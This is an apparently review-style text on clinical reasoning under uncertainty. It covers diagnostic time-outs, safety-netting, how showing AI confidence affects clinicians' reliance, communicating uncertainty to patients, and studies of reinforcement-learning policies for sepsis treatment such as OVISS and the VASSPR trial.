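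Stating in advance how much a test result should change a diagnosis can help doctors revise it by the right amount. Before an exercise test, a doctor might write that the probability of heart disease is 10%, and that a positive result should raise it to about 22%. This makes it harder to jump to 70% when the result arrives. There seems to be little direct evidence for this from clinics. The closest evidence comes from other fields. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing someone else's figure. The experts who first had to give reasons why that figure might be wrong were less influenced by it.

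In a diagnostic time-out, the doctor or team pauses at a set moment, such as before admission or when a patient returns with the same complaint, and asks what else the illness could be. Trials suggest that pausing alone does little to improve diagnosis. Norman and colleagues (2014) told some residents to work quickly through cases on a computer and others to be careful and thorough. Both groups diagnosed about 45% of cases correctly. Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught medical students to recognise and guard against biases, and found no improvement in their diagnoses.

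More structured reflection has worked better. Mamede and colleagues (2010) first had residents work on cases of certain diseases, which led some of them to misdiagnose later cases with similar symptoms. The residents then reviewed those later cases, listing for each possible diagnosis the findings that supported it, those that opposed it, and those they expected but did not see. Their accuracy improved. A useful time-out probably needs prompts like these, which direct the doctor to particular evidence. But these experiments used written cases, so it is unclear how many errors a time-out prevents on a busy ward.

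Safety-netting helps doctors revise a diagnosis after the patient has gone home. The doctor explains that the diagnosis is uncertain, which symptoms should bring the patient back, how soon, and where to go. Of the 865 breathless patients with a negative D-dimer test in the earlier example, 15 still had a lung clot. Scanning all 865 would do more harm than good. The doctor can instead tell each of them to return at once if they faint, cough up blood or become more breathless, so that some of the 15 come back while treatment can still help.

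There is little evidence that advising patients when to return prevents harm, mostly because the illnesses this advice is meant to catch are rare and a trial would have to be very large. Francis and colleagues (2009) tested a booklet for parents of children with coughs, colds and similar infections, which explained how long such illnesses last and when to see a doctor again. Doctors trained to use it prescribed antibiotics to 19.5% of the children, compared with 40.8% in other practices, and the children were no more likely to have to come back. The trial was too small to show whether the booklet helped parents spot a serious infection sooner. Even with advice to return, a parent who hears "it's just a virus" may wait longer when the child gets worse.

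## Does showing a system's uncertainty help clinicians and patients decide?

Showing uncertainty can help people decide, but the measured benefits are small and depend on how the uncertainty is shown. In one experiment, people who were not clinicians made slightly better decisions when they could see the software's confidence in each case, but knowing its overall accuracy made no significant difference. Experiments with doctors have mostly tested advice given without a measure of confidence, and the doctors followed some wrong advice and ignored some good advice. Patients seem to trust a doctor more if she names the likely diagnosis than if she only says she is unsure.

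### What deployed systems show

By the end of March 2024, journals had described at least 130 data-driven decision-support systems that were in use, tested in practice or open to the public. Ninety of them expressed uncertainty in some way. Sixty-eight gave only a probability, such as "risk: 70%", without showing how reliable that figure was. A few added a range, and a few gave the risk as a number of people out of 100.

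Even a simple percentage can be hard to interpret. BASH-GN, which estimates the risk of sleep apnoea (pauses in breathing during sleep), can display "30.9%" and "low risk". The percentage could mean that 31 of 100 similar patients have the condition, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep.

About half of the systems gave a category, such as high or low risk. Only 35 of the papers explained where the boundaries were, and in 17 of those the developers had chosen them arbitrarily. One system called any probability below 50% low risk. If software for lung clots did the same, it would label a patient with a 40% probability of a clot "low risk", even though that is four times the illustrative treatment threshold of 10%.

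Developers rarely check whether displaying uncertainty helps. Only one of the 130 papers tested how the system's uncertain outputs affected decisions. It checked whether an "unsure" category reduced missed cases.

### Forms of display

The table shows some of the options for the earlier patient with chest pain. All the figures are invented.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Angina: 50% | The user can't tell how reliable the 50% is |
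| Interval | Angina: 35–65% | The user may not know what the range covers |
| Word | Angina is likely | People attach different numbers to the same word |
| Ranked list | Angina 50%, reflux 35%, muscle pain 10%, lung clot 5% | A dangerous disease may be at the bottom |
| Prediction set | Angina or reflux | A dangerous disease may be missing |
| Record on similar cases | Right in 82% of similar cases | The figure depends on which cases count as similar |
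| Next step | Repeat the troponin test | The user can't see how strong the case for it is |

Counts of people are often easier to work with than percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to calculate the probability of a disease after a positive test. They got 10% of the answers right when the problem used percentages and 46% when it used numbers of patients.

Showing an interval with an estimate should help in principle. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of how people use AI answers to quiz-style questions, cites earlier work in which people made better decisions with an interval than with the estimate alone. But the interval's width depends on which sources of uncertainty the developer includes. For the ovarian tumour models of Barreñada and colleagues, an interval that covered the modelling choices would be about ten times as wide as one that covered only differences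 between training samples. The narrow interval gives false reassurance, while the wide one will often span the treatment threshold.

The best evidence for showing a list of diagnoses with probabilities comes from a study of skin images by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020). The 302 participants, most of them doctors, raised their accuracy from 63.6% without AI to 77.0% when they could see the software's probability for each possible diagnosis. This display helped more than showing them similar past images. When the researchers made the software give wrong probabilities, it misled even experts. Because the study measured the gain against having no AI, most of it may have come from the software's diagnoses rather than its stated uncertainty.

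Prediction sets vary in length, so a long set indicates that a case is difficult. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that members of the public were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. They did not test clinicians, who must also consider how dangerous a disease left out of the set is.

Zikos and colleagues propose software that recommends a next step when it is uncertain. It could request missing data, hand over the case, or suggest reassessing the patient later if it had too few readings to forecast a trend. It could also withhold its advice where a hospital protocol applied, but alert a clinician if following the protocol might endanger the patient. An instruction is easier to act on than a percentage, but a doctor who sees only the instruction can't compare the software's probability with her own estimate.

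### Overall accuracy or the record on similar cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several displays. They recruited 272 American adults online and asked them to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and job. Participants learned the right answer after each decision. The AI helper was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

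People without the AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw its answers scored 79.0%, and those who also knew that it was right 80% of the time scored 79.6%. Neither result was significantly better than having no AI. People who saw the AI's confidence in each answer scored 82.5%, and people who saw its accuracy on similar cases as well as its overall accuracy scored 81.5%. Both were significantly better than no AI, but each gain was less than two extra correct answers out of 40.

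When the AI was wrong, the displays helped only if the figure shown was low. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's mistakes so that the figure was low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. When it was low, people who saw the confidence figure had 39% lower odds of following the wrong answer than people who saw only the answer, and those who saw the record on similar cases had 45% lower odds. When it was high, the odds were 2.8 times those of the answer-only group with the confidence figure and 1.9 times with the record.

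In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), the same four researchers and a colleague at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center base recommendations for clinical software on a 272-person study. They say that the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The study's data support this only in comparison with the confidence figure, and that difference was not statistically significant. Compared with seeing the answer alone, the record made people more likely to follow those mistakes. Overall scores were also slightly higher with the confidence figure, so the experiment is not a strong reason to prefer the record. The participants were guessing incomes, which needs no training, and doctors might use either display differently.

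The experiment casts doubt on relying on overall accuracy, which doctors often ask for. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, an interview study about software that reads chest X-rays, one doctor said a briefing on the software's high sensitivity reassured her when it reported an X-ray as normal. Overall sensitivity can be a good reason to use the software, but it is the same for every X-ray, so it can't help a doctor decide which results to double-check.

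### When doctors follow a wrong label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors also learn about a system from their own patients' outcomes. Across two experiments, 223 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI label described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

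| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
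| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The physicians kept treating the two groups differently, and at the end they still believed that the drug worked better in the "high sensitivity" group. With the effective drug, about seven of every 30 "low sensitivity" patients missed out on recovery because of how they were treated, compared with fewer than two in the other group. The physicians also failed to notice when the drug did nothing.

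That mistake is understandable for the "high sensitivity" patients. Most of them got the drug and most recovered, so the physicians rarely saw what happened without it. But the physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. They could have noticed the mistake by counting these recoveries.

The experiments exaggerate how much doctors depend on such a label, because the doctors knew nothing else about the patients. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and many may have assumed that it had. The label also included no measure of uncertainty, so the study can't show whether a warning would have helped. Still, the study gives a reason for software to display a running tally of its own results, because doctors may not notice a pattern of errors in the outcomes they see.

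A similar effect can appear in real diagnostic tasks. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Some of that gap may exist because the cases the software got wrong were also harder for clinicians.

### When doctors discount good advice

Doctors can also give AI too little weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care doctors six invented cases of a possible urinary infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a positive or negative result. The researchers told some doctors that the result came from a dipstick urine test and others that it came from an AI tool, and gave both groups the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%).

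The doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result. The average change after an AI result was 7.6 points (41%) smaller. Of the doctors who received AI results, 34% hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who received dipstick results.

Doctors responded least to negative AI results, relative to how informative those results were. If a patient has a 50% probability of infection, a positive result should raise it to 67% and a negative result should lower it to 25%. The doctors' average responses to the dipstick imply nearly correct estimates of 68% and 23%. Their responses to the AI imply 65% and 35%, as if positive and negative results were equally informative. Danish doctors learn that this dipstick test is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. They apparently had no such rule for the AI,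 and giving them its sensitivity and specificity was not enough to correct their estimates.

Doctors who had planned to prescribe an antibiotic were 38% less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result.

The doctors may have had good reason to discount the AI somewhat. The researchers said that the tool used the patient's medical history, part of which the doctors had already read in the case description, and a careful doctor would avoid counting it twice. But that would not explain why the doctors who did use the AI gave too little weight only to its negative results, and responded to its positive results as strongly as to positive dipstick results.

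The doctors also tended to count the same evidence twice. In a later part of the survey, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Huang and colleagues told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so it added no new information. These doctors changed their estimates about as much as doctors who believed that the two results were independent. In similar cases, adding a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used almost doubled the rate of antibiotic prescribing. More than 75% of the doctors still wanted to see the dipstick result separately. Software could accommodate this by showing one combined probability and listing the results that contributed to it.

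Dermatologists discounted AI advice even more in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The advice corrected 139 answers and made about 82 wrong, a small net gain.

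These results probably differ from those of Vinas and colleagues because of what else the doctors knew. Dermatologists could examine the image, and the Danish doctors had symptoms to consider, but the physicians treating the invented disease had only the AI's label and the outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of them. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI. A display that simply raises or lowers trust in every answer would reduce one of these problems and worsen the other.

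### Explanations add weight to wrong advice too

An explanation might help a doctor decide which advice to trust. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, whom they often call physicians. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100% among five possible drugs, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73% of the time. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also saw an explanation.

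The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One recommendation, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two options with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two options with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Across both formats, explanations raised that probability by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the net effect was a gain of about 3.3 points. If these effects stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good only if the AI were right less than about 44% of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but in real treatment decisions some mistakes are more harmful than others.

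The harm was greatest for students who had first chosen the right drug. When the AI then gave wrong advice, they ended up giving the right drug a probability of 35.7% if the AI offered no explanation and 21.3% if it did. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people treat a good explanation as evidence that the advice is right, although a language model's explanation sounds equally convincing when the advice is wrong.

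They also conclude, on weak evidence, that showing probabilities makes the problem worse. Explaining wrong advice lowered students' performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without, but the difference between these drops is only slightly larger than its standard error. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities with an explanation also did better than those who saw a single explained recommendation (11.6% against 7.3%). Probabilities made students more cautious about all advice, which helped when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. Without explanations, students did about equally well overall with either format.

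Other studies of explanations are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 34 studies that measured the effect on clinicians' decisions, 23 of which reported better diagnosis. But in at least one of those 23, doctors saw the AI's diagnosis along with its explanation, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. The kind of explanation probably matters too. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. A doctor can check whether a patient has the swollen leg that an explanation mentions, but a general account of why clots cause breathlessness gives her nothing to check in that patient.

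### Faster diagnosis without better accuracy

In the ALLIANCE trial, diagnostic software called Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use, saved doctors time but did not make them more accurate. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues reported the trial in an August 2026 preprint, which MedPage Today covered that September in *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

The trial randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to work with or without Prof. Valmed on three published cases of rare inflammatory diseases. Doctors in the comparison group could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah.

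Doctors using the Prof. Valmed software got their first-choice diagnosis right in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for those using ordinary reference sources, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Both groups had started at about 22–23% accuracy, so the software helped, but no more than ordinary sources did.

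In the Prof. Valmed group, the doctors' confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap widened from 17 points to 24. The comparison group was overconfident too. Kremer and colleagues also found signs of substantial over-reliance on the software, while under-reliance was uncommon.

Prof. Valmed's first choice was right only 33.3% of the time, which helps explain why it didn't improve the doctors' accuracy. The trial used just three cases, so a different selection could have given a quite different result. By contrast, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with ordinary resources and the model alone. However, they took 505 seconds per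 case instead of 287.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists, also found that confidence rose without a matching rise in accuracy. Doctors' confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether a display works.

### Should clinicians see the uncertainty?

The main argument for showing uncertainty is that a doctor can't question a doubtful answer if it looks the same as a reliable one. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Doctors also need a probability to apply a treatment threshold, since a doctor who sees only "no clot" can't tell whether the patient's risk is 1% or 9%.

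However, *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore information about a system's uncertainty if it is too complex, inconsistent or badly placed in their workflow, and may treat the software's output as simply right or wrong.

Clinicians may trust software more just because it displays its uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see where the software was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement only if the physicians still noticed the wrong outlines, which trust ratings and review times don't measure.

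On balance, there is a good case for showing the software's confidence if it is calibrated and is lower in cases where the software is more likely to be wrong. If it isn't lower in those cases, the income experiment suggests that showing it can make people follow confident mistakes more often. A language model's stated confidence is often too high, so a hospital should recalibrate it before showing it to doctors.

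The display should also show how the estimate affects the decision. For a patient with a 12% probability of a lung clot, "12%, treatment usually worthwhile above 10%" is more useful than "low risk" or "88% confident: no clot", because it is quick to read and shows the doctor that a small change in the estimate could reverse the decision. Researchers could test such a display against a plain recommendation by measuring how often doctors correct the software's mistakes and how often they reject its good advice.

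### How patients understand uncertainty

Patients also need to know how uncertain the system is, because their treatment thresholds differ. They can't weigh the harms for themselves if the doctor mentions only the recommendation.

Words are a poor way to express the size of a risk. European drug leaflets use "common" for side effects that occur in 1–10% of people. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) described side effects to people taking statins with either a word like this or a number. Those who read that constipation was common estimated their own risk at 34% on average, while those given the number estimated 8%. A patient who overestimates a risk that much may refuse a drug that would help her.

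Expressing uncertainty in numbers may reduce trust less than expressing it in words. In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) presented facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. The experiments weren't about a patient's own health, where an uncertain answer may be more upsetting.

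How a doctor phrases an uncertain diagnosis may affect whether people follow her advice. Bhise, Meyer and colleagues (2018) asked 71 parents to imagine a doctor's visit with a sick child. The doctor either said directly that she was unsure of the diagnosis, listed several possible diagnoses, or named the most likely one. Parents who read the direct statement trusted the doctor less, thought her less competent and were less willing to follow her advice. The study was small and measured intentions, not behaviour.

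This does not justify hiding the uncertainty, since "most likely" also tells the parent that the diagnosis could be wrong. But some people may hear the phrase as a firm answer, and the study did not establish whether parents would be quicker to return if the child got worse. A doctor can give the likely diagnosis along with the chance that it is wrong and a plan. She might tell a breathless patient with a negative D-dimer test, "A clot is unlikely. About 17 in 1,000 people with your result still have one, so these are the symptoms that should bring you straight back."

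### Going home without a diagnosis

More than a third of patients leave American emergency departments without a clear diagnosis. For these conversations, Rising, Powell and colleagues (2020) worked with patients and clinicians to develop the Uncertainty Communication Checklist, which has 21 items. The doctor should:

- summarise the tests and their results;
- explain which dangerous conditions now seem unlikely, and that the cause of the symptoms is still unknown;
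- say who the patient should see next, and when;
- explain how to manage the symptoms at home;
- list the symptoms that mean the patient should come back.

Other items cover how the doctor communicates, such as giving the patient a chance to ask questions. None of the items requires a numerical probability, and a patient who knows what to watch for and whom to call can act on the uncertainty without one.

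Training with the checklist changes what doctors say. Rising and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned emergency medicine residents to receive training immediately or later. The training included online material and practice with feedback. In consultations with actors playing patients, trained residents were far more likely to meet the required standard than those still waiting for training. The trial did not measure whether real patients understood their situation better, worried less or came back sooner when they got worse.

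## How should a treatment plan change as the patient responds?

A treatment plan should change when new evidence makes a different treatment, or no treatment, the better choice. The patient's response is part of that evidence, but it reveals little about the diagnosis if most people with the same symptoms get better anyway. Software can learn from trials or hospital records when to change treatment. Records can mislead it, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. In septic shock, records suggested that starting one drug earlier would save lives, but starting it earlier did not improve survival in a later trial.

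### What an improvement proves

To judge whether a patient's improvement on a drug supports the diagnosis, a doctor needs to know how often patients without the disease improve, as well as how well the drug works. In an example with invented figures, a patient with a cough and fever has a 50% probability of bacterial pneumonia, and the doctor prescribes an antibiotic. Within three days, 80% of patients with bacterial pneumonia feel better on the drug, but so do 70% of patients with a virus, because most viral infections clear up without treatment. Feeling better has a likelihood ratio of 80/70, or 1.14, which raises the probability of bacterial pneumonia only to 53%. If just 10% of the patients with a virus felt better, the likelihood ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise to 89%.

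Clinics have long used patients' response to treatment to look for tuberculosis. The doctor prescribes an ordinary antibiotic that hardly affects tuberculosis. If the patient improves, the doctor assumes that some other infection caused the cough. Divala, Corbett and colleagues (2023), in *Trial-of-antibiotics to assist tuberculosis diagnosis*, tested this assumption on 1,583 adults who had a cough and had been unwell for at least two weeks. They randomly assigned participants to amoxicillin, azithromycin or no immediate antibiotic, and asked them a week later whether they felt better.

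| Treatment | Felt better, no tuberculosis found | Felt better, tuberculosis confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| No immediate antibiotic | 79% of 392 | 74% of 39 |
| Amoxicillin | 89% of 387 | 77% of 30 |
| Azithromycin | 89% of 383 | 89% of 28 |

Most people felt better whether or not they had tuberculosis, and whether or not they took an antibiotic. For amoxicillin, the likelihood ratio for tuberculosis was 0.86 with improvement and 2.2 without it. About 6.3% of the participants had confirmed tuberculosis. Improvement would lower that probability to 5.5%, and lack of improvement would raise it to 13%. Both results are above the treatment thresholds of 2–3% that de Rooij and colleagues calculated, and below the 20–50% at which most doctors said they would treat, so the response would not change the decision by either standard.

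These ratios are imprecise because so few participants had tuberculosis, but the earlier evidence was not strong either. *Utility of broad-spectrum antibiotics for diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis in adults* pooled eight observational studies and found a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 73%, so improvement on antibiotics has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 for tuberculosis.

The test also uses a lot of antibiotics. Participants took about 570 courses in each antibiotic group, compared with 93 in the group that got none at first. Between 1% and 2% of each group died, went into hospital or had a missed case of tuberculosis within four weeks, though these events were too rare for the trial to detect a small difference between the groups.

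### Reviewing antibiotics after two or three days

Hospital doctors often start an antibiotic before they know whether the patient has a bacterial infection, because waiting could be fatal. The English guidance *Start Smart – Then Focus* tells them to review the prescription after 48 to 72 hours. They then stop the drug, switch from a drip to tablets, change the antibiotic, or continue.

The review is well timed because blood cultures can usually detect bacteria within two days. Their results are often better evidence of the cause of the illness than the patient's improvement is. If the cultures are negative and a scan shows heart failure, the heart drugs may explain her improvement, and the doctor can probably stop the antibiotic. If the cultures show a particular bacterium, the doctor can choose a drug that targets it.

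The treatment threshold also rises as a patient becomes stable, so the probability of infection that justified starting the drug may be too low to justify continuing it.

The doctor who reviews a prescription is often not the one who wrote it, and may assume that a colleague had a good reason. Llewelyn and colleagues (2023) tested a way to address this in 39 British hospital organisations. Prescribers recorded at the start whether an infection was "possible" or "probable", and staff had training and prompts to make a definite decision at the review. Antibiotic use fell by about 5% a year. Recording the original uncertainty probably makes it easier for the next doctor to stop the antibiotic.

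### Planning more than one step

A dynamic treatment regime is a rule for choosing the next treatment based on the patient's history, including past treatments and the patient's response to them. A simple example is "Give the antibiotic, stop on day three if the cultures are negative and the fever has gone, and otherwise change the drug."

The best first treatment may not be the one with the best immediate result. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 50%. The best second treatment cures 20% of the remaining patients if A was given first, but 60% if B was. Starting with B therefore cures 80% of patients overall, compared with 68% for A. To find the best first treatment, an analyst works backwards, choosing the best second treatment for each possible history and then comparing the first treatments, assuming the best second one will follow.

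The most reliable data on how to adjust treatment as a patient responds come from trials that randomise patients more than once. Pelham and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 146 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to start with either behavioural therapy or a low dose of medication. If a child did not respond well enough, they randomly chose between giving more of the same treatment and adding the other one. Children who started with behavioural therapy broke fewer classroom rules. Because both steps were randomised, families' treatment preferences were unlikely to explain the difference.

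Such trials can compare only a few sequences, whereas an intensive-care team may adjust treatment every hour. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises a total reward. The software can't try millions of actions on patients, as it can in a game, so it usually learns from records of what doctors did.

### Testing a policy on old records

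The software must then estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, sets out the usual method, which gives each patient in the records a weight:

weight = probability of the patient's treatment under the new policy / probability of that treatment under the doctors' policy

If doctors gave a drug to 20% of a certain kind of patient and the new policy would give it to all of them, each treated patient's outcome gets a weight of five and each untreated patient's outcome gets a weight of zero. The weighted average of the outcomes is the estimated value of the new policy.

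When there is a sequence of decisions, the software multiplies the weights for each step, and soon very few patients still count towards the result. If a policy makes 20 yes-or-no decisions and doctors agreed with each one 80% of the time, only about 115 of 10,000 patients would have had the recommended treatment throughout. A dataset that looks huge then gives an imprecise answer, and a few unusual patients can largely determine that answer.

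Confounding, which occurs when something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, is harder to detect. Suppose a drug has no effect. Among 100 severely ill patients, 80 get the drug, and half die whether or not they get it. Among 100 milder cases, 20 get the drug, and 10% die either way. Overall, 42 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated patients, so the drug appears to increase deaths. The analyst can correct this by comparing patients of equal severity, but only if the records include how ill they were. Weisenthal points out that analysts can't tell from the data alone whether an important factor is missing.

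### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became the main test of this approach. It can cause dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors treat with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, and too much can also do harm.

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned from about 17,000 intensive-care stays. It sorted patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its advice.

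That last result is weaker than it looks. Software that always recommended no drugs could pass the same test, because the patients who got no drugs were mostly the least ill. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) warned about this kind of comparison, and about estimates that depend on a few patients. Jeter and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the doses the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients made clinical sense.

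*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), a small study of 155 patients at one hospital, shows how easily the problem arises even without AI. The hospital's protocol was to add a second drug, vasopressin, once the dose of the usual vasopressor, norepinephrine, reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't. But the study's figures imply that 63 of the 98 patients treated by the protocol never reached that dose, so for these patients, who had milder shock, following it meant not adding vasopressin. Of the 57 others, 38 had reached the dose and did not get vasopressin. The difference in mortality remained after adjustment for several measures of severity, but as de Nadal acknowledges, it does not show that following the protocol saved lives.

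### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower treatment decision than the AI Clinician's. Their model, OVISS, decides each hour whether to start vasopressin in a patient already on norepinephrine. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, using a reward that combined survival with short-term signs of recovery, such as higher blood pressure and a lower dose of norepinephrine. They then tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

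| | Doctors | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When doctors' decisions agreed with the model, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If following the model caused the whole difference, about 35 of every 100 patients would die instead of 40.

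This study was more careful than the AI Clinician study. The researchers adjusted for changes in each patient's condition over time and ran checks designed to expose false associations. But doctors had rarely started vasopressin when the model advised it. Of the 2,362 patients who received the drug and for whom the model recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. An hour also counted as agreement if the doctor did not start vasopressin and the model did not recommend starting it.

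The result also depended on technical choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave each part of the reward equal weight, or gave later rewards somewhat less weight. Their calculations also imply that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it made agreement with the model about 1.46 times as likely and made death less likely by the same ratio. A hidden factor could plausibly be that strong in sepsis, because the records used did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it.

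Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, identify further weaknesses. The model loses 20 points for a death and gains 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so small gains repeated every hour could outweigh a death. It also considers the patient's current measurements but not the recent trend, so it can't distinguish a recovering patient from a deteriorating one with the same current measurements. The simple rules used for comparison were poor ones, such as waiting until norepinephrine reached 0.7 to start vasopressin, and starting it at 0.25 would be a fairer comparison.

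Murray and colleagues also note that the benefit was larger than randomised trials of such drugs would suggest. A pooled analysis of those trials found a 5% lower risk of death, with a confidence interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

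### What happened in a trial

The randomised VASSPR trial has since tested the central idea of starting vasopressin earlier. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between a policy of starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and a policy of waiting until it reached 0.4. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

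Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reported in October that researchers at Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City had found no improvement in survival from giving a septic shock drug earlier. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported in November that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality. Both reports appear to be about VASSPR.

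The trial did not test OVISS, which also uses the time since shock began, organ failure and lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. Doctors in the trial could also depart from their hospital's policy, which may have made the two groups more alike. So OVISS could still correctly identify which patients need the drug early. But it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, so most of its expected benefit would have to come from treating more people sooner. The trial makes it more likely that confounding produced much of the apparent benefit.

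### When the data are thin

A treatment policy learned from patient records is least reliable where it departs furthest from normal practice. Suppose 80% of 30 patients survived on an unusual dose and 75% of 3,000 survived on the usual one. Software that compares only these averages would pick the unusual dose, even though its true survival rate could easily be as low as 66%. If the software instead compared the lower ends of the two confidence intervals, it would pick the usual dose, whose lower end is about 73%.

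Other methods keep the policy close to what doctors do. Weisenthal describes one that subtracts a penalty from a policy's expected benefit. The penalty grows as the policy departs from normal practice. Without it, the method doesn't take normal practice into account, but a very large penalty makes the policy copy doctors' decisions, including their mistakes. Nobody has a reliable way to choose the penalty's size. Laroche and colleagues (2019) proposed copying existing practice only when the records contain too few examples of the alternative.

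The software can also give advice without recommending a single treatment. Tang and colleagues (2020) designed a system that lists every treatment it estimates to be nearly as good as the best and lets the clinician choose. Fatemi and colleagues (2021) trained software to identify treatments to avoid, without having to find the best one. Both teams tested their methods on sepsis records, not on patients.

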